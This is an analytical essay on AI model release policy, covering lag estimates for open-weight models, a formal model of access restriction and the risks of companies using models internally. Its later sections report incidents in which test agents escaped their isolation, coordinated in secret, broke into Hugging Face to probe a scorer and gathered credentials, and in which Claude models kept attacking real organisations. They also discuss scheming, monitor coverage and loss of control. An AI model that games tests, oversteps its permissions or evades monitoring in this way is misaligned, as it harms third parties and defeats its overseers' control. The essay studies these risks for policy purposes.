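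By late November 2026, some observers expected Chinese models to fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the gap of three to six months could grow to as much as nine. It cites defences against distillation and tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips, which had reportedly delayed Z.ai's releases. Because both were happening at once, it would be hard to tell which had caused any widening of the gap.

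Distillation relies on querying a model, so withholding the model prevents it and selling only the model's results makes it harder. A limit on access can therefore lengthen the delay before others build a comparable model, and the limit depends on that delay.

A model can be stolen even if its developer never releases it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves, and a thief who copied the weights would get the whole model at once. But the thief would also need the hardware to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which rules out most people who could download the file. A state that stole a model would also have reason to keep it to itself. Theft would therefore probably give a few powerful groups use of a model long before petty criminals had it.

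### How far behind open models are

Epoch measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch's previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

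AISI tested the models only on hacking, using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks to attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the longer network attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model and judged its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

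Newer figures exist for both kinds of ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports Epoch's result for GLM-5.3 in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it.

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
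| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The methods differ too much to show whether the gap is growing. AISI thinks it has narrowed, after being between six and ten months for most of 2025. But every figure in the table is well under a year, so the critics are right that abilities spread soon after a developer puts them on sale.

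The true delay may be longer than these numbers. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and the models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's four-month gap would then be nearly eight months.

A lag measures how long ago the leading models were at a follower's level, so it doesn't show how long the follower will take to reach their current level. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, but its successors may take longer than that to match Fable 5.2, which has 65 points on a widely used index to Kimi's 47, according to Tom's Hardware. AISI gives a similar warning about its own result, because GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking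 ability that the institute had seen.

Researchers can measure a lag only against models they can test, and Epoch points out that leading companies don't always release their best ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's own figures for November show an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2. If a company used a model privately for six months before selling it, and open models caught up four months after that, the ability would have taken ten months to spread. If the company never sold the model, nobody could distil it, and competitors might not know what was possible. The published lags are therefore very weak evidence of how long a fully withheld ability would stay scarce.

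### What would have to be finished in time

A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues for treating it as time to adapt. The main reason to do so is the access effect. As an ability gets cheaper, keeping it scarce means watching more and more people, whereas preparing for it takes one large effort. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

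Software users have to install security fixes before attackers gain the ability to exploit the flaws. According to a report on Epoch's list, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies may therefore need to cut the wait between writing a fix and delivering it from weeks to hours.

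Governments can help sort the flaws that people find with AI. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks these flaws and passes them to the people who defend critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

Other preparations take much longer than the lag. A country can't build a vaccine factory in six months, so that kind of work has to begin before any model has the ability. In some fields, such work may never be enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one designed.

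The performance effect adds a further difficulty because the leading companies produce new abilities while defenders are still preparing for earlier ones, and the same technicians have to deal with both. The leaders' better models can help them do this, which is the idea behind the defender-first programmes.

### Who has to wait

Withholding a model helps only if it delays attackers more than defenders. Commey's paper turns this condition into a mathematical model. A developer already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses among four policies:

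- controlled access through a hosted service or an approved list;
- early access for selected defenders, then public release;
- open weights with default safeguards;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

The choice of whether to limit access to a model affects three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as states and organised criminals, can steal, distil, buy or build a substitute. *Opportunistic adversaries* attack only if attacking is easy. *Defenders* are scattered across many organisations, and they protect more systems when more of them have the model.

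If the developer restricts access, a group's chance of still lacking a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which the group obtains one and 1/λ is its average wait. Commey's first result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the ability than it gives defenders whenever the adversaries' λ is higher. The second is that release matters most to whoever would otherwise still be waiting, because it gives everyone the model. The table applies the formula at one year, using Commey's illustrative rates for the first two groups.

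| Group | Average wait under restriction | Has a substitute after a year | Gains access through release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

Here, release helps defenders more than it helps the most skilled attackers, but it helps opportunists most. The first two rows therefore support openness, while the last is evidence against it. Which matters more depends on how much harm each group would do with the model, which the waiting times don't measure.

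The third result is that a simple version of the model can have a threshold speed of substitution. If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than that, open release does more good than control. Commey stresses that this threshold may not exist, because control is better at any speed of substitution if there is enough opportunistic misuse or a large enough loss from being unable to recall the weights. The fourth result is that the threshold falls if defence benefits more from having many people involved.

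The last result gives the chance that selected defenders finish before both the adversaries and the public get the model:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' rate of deployment, λ is the adversaries' rate of substitution and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take about five months on average and adversaries take about 13, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time. If both take six months, it succeeds 49% of the time. If defenders take two years and adversaries take three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start wouldn't raise that much.

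Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not the probability that each policy is right, because nobody has measured most of the inputs. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%. Commey also assumes that each group finds a substitute independently, so the model doesn't cover a leak that gives everyone the weights on the same day.

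Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, later said a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic, Papadatos, replied that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

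A developer could have met Hugging Face's need without opening the weights to everyone, for example by approving an emergency service for known responders in advance. Commey recommends planning for this. The case is therefore better evidence against poorly designed restrictions than against restricting access at all.

### Adapting to a system that resists control

All of Commey's groups are people using a model. A model acting on its own could enter the calculation only as part of the one-off loss from releasing it, a value the reader has to supply.

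Adaptation works against misuse largely because defenders have better tools. By the time a gang can download a model, banks and software companies have one that is months newer. The same advantage helps against a runaway agent built on an old open model. System owners will have patched many of the flaws it can find, and stronger models can help track it down.

Defenders lose the advantage of having a stronger model if the system that escapes control is the newest one. Nobody outside the company that built it has a better model to use against it, and the company may not be able to trust its own other copies. Defenders may also have no time to prepare. They can adapt to misuse between the day the leading company's model gains an ability and the day criminals get it, but a system could escape control as soon as it has the ability.

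The most useful preparation for that danger is better oversight inside the company, such as ways of checking what a model is planning. The company needs this oversight before it trains or runs a system that its current methods can't monitor. It chooses when to do that, so the deadline has little to do with how quickly open models catch up. A company worried about competitors may go ahead before the oversight is ready, which is why some people in the industry want the leading developers to slow down together.

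### Agreeing on a limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on development in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would not go beyond an agreed point until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

Pachocki would define the point partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text (lower is better). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.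 If these are natural logarithms, a model in that range would give the correct token a probability of about one half on average.

With such a measure, developers wouldn't have to guess which dangerous ability was coming. But perplexity reflects only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including models trained to reason. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and wants to use other measurements as well.

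Developers also train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports this objection from Microsoft's AI chief and says that Pachocki set no initial limit or date. Citing Reuters, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that Pachocki didn't say who would verify compliance.

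Even a well-measured limit would not stop abilities below it from spreading. Pilz and colleagues describe how, once better performance stops being useful, the leaders' advantage shrinks and smaller developers catch up as costs fall. A common limit would deliberately create a similar ceiling. If the leading companies stopped at some level for two years, many others would probably reach it. The companies would have to choose a level that is tolerable in almost anyone's hands, or find a way to bind everyone who could reach it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open models would accept a cap at all.

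Developers outside the agreement also limit how long a slowdown can last. Amodei wrote in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, those projects will pull ahead. A four-month pause would reduce a six-month lead to two months. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. In practice, she writes, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better". One way to get a larger lead is to use AI to speed up AI research, which is the development Pachocki most wants to have under control first.

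An agreement that included Chinese developers would remove much of this problem, but it would need checks that each side trusted. It would also require companies to wait before building a dangerous system, whereas vetting customers or filtering answers lets them build it and decide who may use it.

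## Risks from systems that are never released

A company that doesn't release a new model will usually still use it internally. If the model can escape control there, as the second part of the fourth premise implies, restricting access protects people mainly against misuse by outsiders.

### What differs inside the company

Developers use their best models before customers do. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

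An early account of why this might be the more dangerous setting came from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, admitted that much of it was speculative, because companies published very little about their own use of AI. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, later compared the two settings point by point. The main differences are these:

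| | Public hosted service | Inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, filters, usage rules | Often fewer; some staff use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request |
| The AI's permissions | Limited tools | May include the company's code, training runs and other AI systems |
| Version | Fairly stable between releases | The newest, which may change from week to week |
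| Most sensitive work | Customers' projects | Research on the next model |
| Who might notice a fault | Users, outside researchers, journalists, competitors | Staff |

Companies have good reasons for most of this. Testers can't measure what a model can do if it keeps refusing, and an agent that runs experiments needs computers to run them on. Misuse is also less likely among employees the company knows than among the many anonymous users of a public service, although an employee could still steal a model or use it for private ends. But knowing who the users are doesn't protect against a system that acts on its own.

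Stix and colleagues add that a company has weaker incentives to make its internal systems safe. When a public product misbehaves, the company loses customers and its reputation suffers, but outsiders may never hear about an internal tool that misbehaves in the same way.

### Research on the next model

A model might have goals its developers didn't intend and hide them, which Stix and colleagues call scheming. If such a model helped build its successor, it could tamper with the successor's training data or with the tests meant to catch such goals, an opportunity no customer could give it. The successor might then have the same goals and hide them better. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call this a misalignment cycle in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

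Nobody has reported such a cycle, but companies are quickly giving AI more of the work where one could begin. Pistillo and colleagues write that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Its staff still set the overall direction and decide what to release.

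Anthropic's automated monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, staff read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. This may be enough if the monitors rarely miss anything serious, because most of the work in them is presumably routine. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

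Reviewers also have to act quickly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control in internal use as being unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, an OpenAI monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. In that time, 1,000 agents could do 2,500 hours of work, more than a full-time employee does in a year.

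### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test that used 898 tasks to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI opened to the public that same week, also took part.

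OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part, but over 90% of those active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in.

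The agents were trying to pass their test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI says its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

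This falls short of the power-seeking that worries Carlsmith, but some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The goal of doing well on a test was enough to cause this. Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and joined anyway, while others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some of its training. It says the incident did not affect its customers'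 data.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious this was, and the company restarted its tests.

The finding on motive is fairly independent of OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say that, apart from the removals they note, it cut nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't investigate the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster or check the company's account of its response, so the evidence on both comes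 from OpenAI.

### Three organisations reached by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task was to attack a fictional network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test machines had left the machines connected to it. Claude mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

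The three models involved behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't. It published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems.
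- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

The research model was the newest, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three models that faced different situations. Anthropic saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the incidents began, but the faulty connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept going once it knew the company was real.

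The mistakes were rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. They were also hard to notice. The earliest incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything either.

### What restricting customers would have changed

Limiting who could use these models would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they all happened in the companies' own tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the two disclosures showed the risk was no longer hypothetical, though they didn't establish an industry pattern. By November, Pistillo and colleagues could cite incidents involving all the leading AI companies. They write that internal use led to all of the year's "bounded" cases of loss of control, meaning ones that people can still contain.

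That may overstate the difference between internal and external use. Mythos 5 also affected real organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which is an outside body. Developers can also search records of their own use more easily than records of their customers' use, which they don't always keep.

The incidents also give defenders of separation some support, because the companies already had safeguards that could have helped. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It hadn't applied its monitoring of models' reasoning to the test, but it estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

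These are the companies' own estimates, and OpenAI improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the monitor might do less well against a new kind of incident. Even so, the estimates suggest that a developer can separate capability from danger to some extent by controlling what a model may do and monitoring what it does. Limiting which customers may use the model doesn't remove the need for either measure.

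The harm in these cases was limited, and none shows that a system could resist a determined attempt to shut it down. OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days but stopped them once it understood what was happening. Anthropic reports that Claude never copied itself out of the test environment. The incidents also took place in cybersecurity tests, where hacking was the task, so they are only indirect evidence about what models would do while helping to build their successors.

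### The employees' warning

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

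Mills cites more than two dozen sources and names none. Employees may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers can't tell how much each source knew about the tests or how many colleagues disagreed. The sources may not all work at the companies, and two dozen people are weak evidence of what "many" employees think. In Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, dismisses such fears as a distraction. He also says "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe.

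Some public evidence supports the report. OpenAI had already abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its instructions. The companies also don't dispute Mills's account in the replies she quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic accepted the critics' point that the danger can exist before release. It replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

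IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes the reaction in Congress. Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year.

### Internal use, slower development or no further training

A company that kept its strongest models for internal use could still sell some of their benefits. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that companies are considering limited products for business, science and mathematics. Like Claude Security, these products would do a lot to prevent misuse by outsiders. But keeping a model internal could make loss of control more likely if the company used it more heavily in its own research. Stix and colleagues expected competition to push companies to keep models internal, because a model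 that speeds up AI research may be worth more as a secret than as a product. This secrecy would also concentrate power in the companies.

Slower development addresses loss of control more directly, because it gives researchers time to improve their oversight before a more capable system exists. OpenAI did this on a small scale after the Hugging Face attack. It paused some training and, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, began to require monitoring of their reasoning during all training and testing that involves tool use. The extra time helps only if researchers use it to make progress on safety, and rivals may not slow down too.

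Stopping all further training would prevent new, more capable models, but companies would still have the ones that alarmed their employees. They could make those models more powerful without retraining them, by giving them better software, more computing power or wider permissions. A halt would therefore also have to limit how companies use their existing models. It would sacrifice more than any other option, because people would give up whatever future models might do for medicine and science. It would also be hard to enforce on developers who disagreed.

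### Whether release would only add to the risk

A defender of restricted access could object that a company still uses a model internally after releasing it. Release would then add risks from customers without removing any inside the company, so withholding the model would have to be safer.

If nothing else changed, withholding a model from release would reduce risk. Suppose that internal use carries a 2% chance per year of a serious loss of control, and that release would add one percentage point. Withholding the model would cut the total annual risk from 3% to 2%. That is worth doing, but two thirds of the risk would remain.

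However, withholding a model can change how a company uses it. Outsiders can't test a model they don't have, and the company has less reason to fix faults that customers will never see. If these effects raised the internal risk from 2% to 3%, withholding the model would not reduce the overall risk of loss of control. Withholding could also lower the risk, because income from a released model pays for training the next one. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities.

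Release may also add less risk than the number of users suggests, if the public version has much better safeguards. If OpenAI's reported 100-fold reduction is accurate, 30,000 unprotected agents would be as likely to cause a break-in as 3 million protected ones doing the same work. Most customers don't ask their agents to hack, which lowers the risk further, but some give their agents wide permissions and supervise them badly.

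The dangers of internal use are a good reason to keep managing a model's risks after deciding to withhold it. A model that is too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous to use for research with the same permissions and oversight as before. But these dangers are not a good argument for release, which would still expose the public to misuse, a risk these figures leave out. A company also couldn't undo the release of open weights.

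### Rules for use behind closed doors

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, do this in part. They require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send regulators summaries of those risks, normally every three months.

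Kwon and Casper find several gaps in these laws:

- Developers must review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word.
- Each company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A model that gains a new tool or a little more training every day could change a great deal without any single change seeming important.
- Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results, and have no independent way to check them.

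The European Union's code of practice has a similar weakness. Developers must give regulators a detailed report when they put a model on the market, but if the model stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a general description of its safety procedures.

Stricter deadlines for reporting incidents would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it made the connection. Requiring monitoring during the test, or making someone responsible for following up the warning signs from May, would have been more useful. Stix and colleagues recommended rules of this kind in 2025, under which companies would test for scheming before using a model internally, limit which staff and AI systems could use it, and set up a board to oversee these decisions.

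Pistillo and colleagues propose measurements that would show whether such oversight works. A company could plant faults in its agents' work and report how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly tests its staff by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray screens. Companies would also report how long they take to deal with a flagged problem and which decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run.

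Regulators would still need a way to check what companies tell them. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with direct access to monitoring data. The investigation at OpenAI shows that outsiders can do useful work inside an AI company when it cooperates. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, in the most extensive independent assessment so far, the company redacted most of the decisive evidence. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public description of a company's defences would help a dishonest employee get around them. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies send those details to regulators in confidence and publish more of what they know about misbehaviour by the AI itself.
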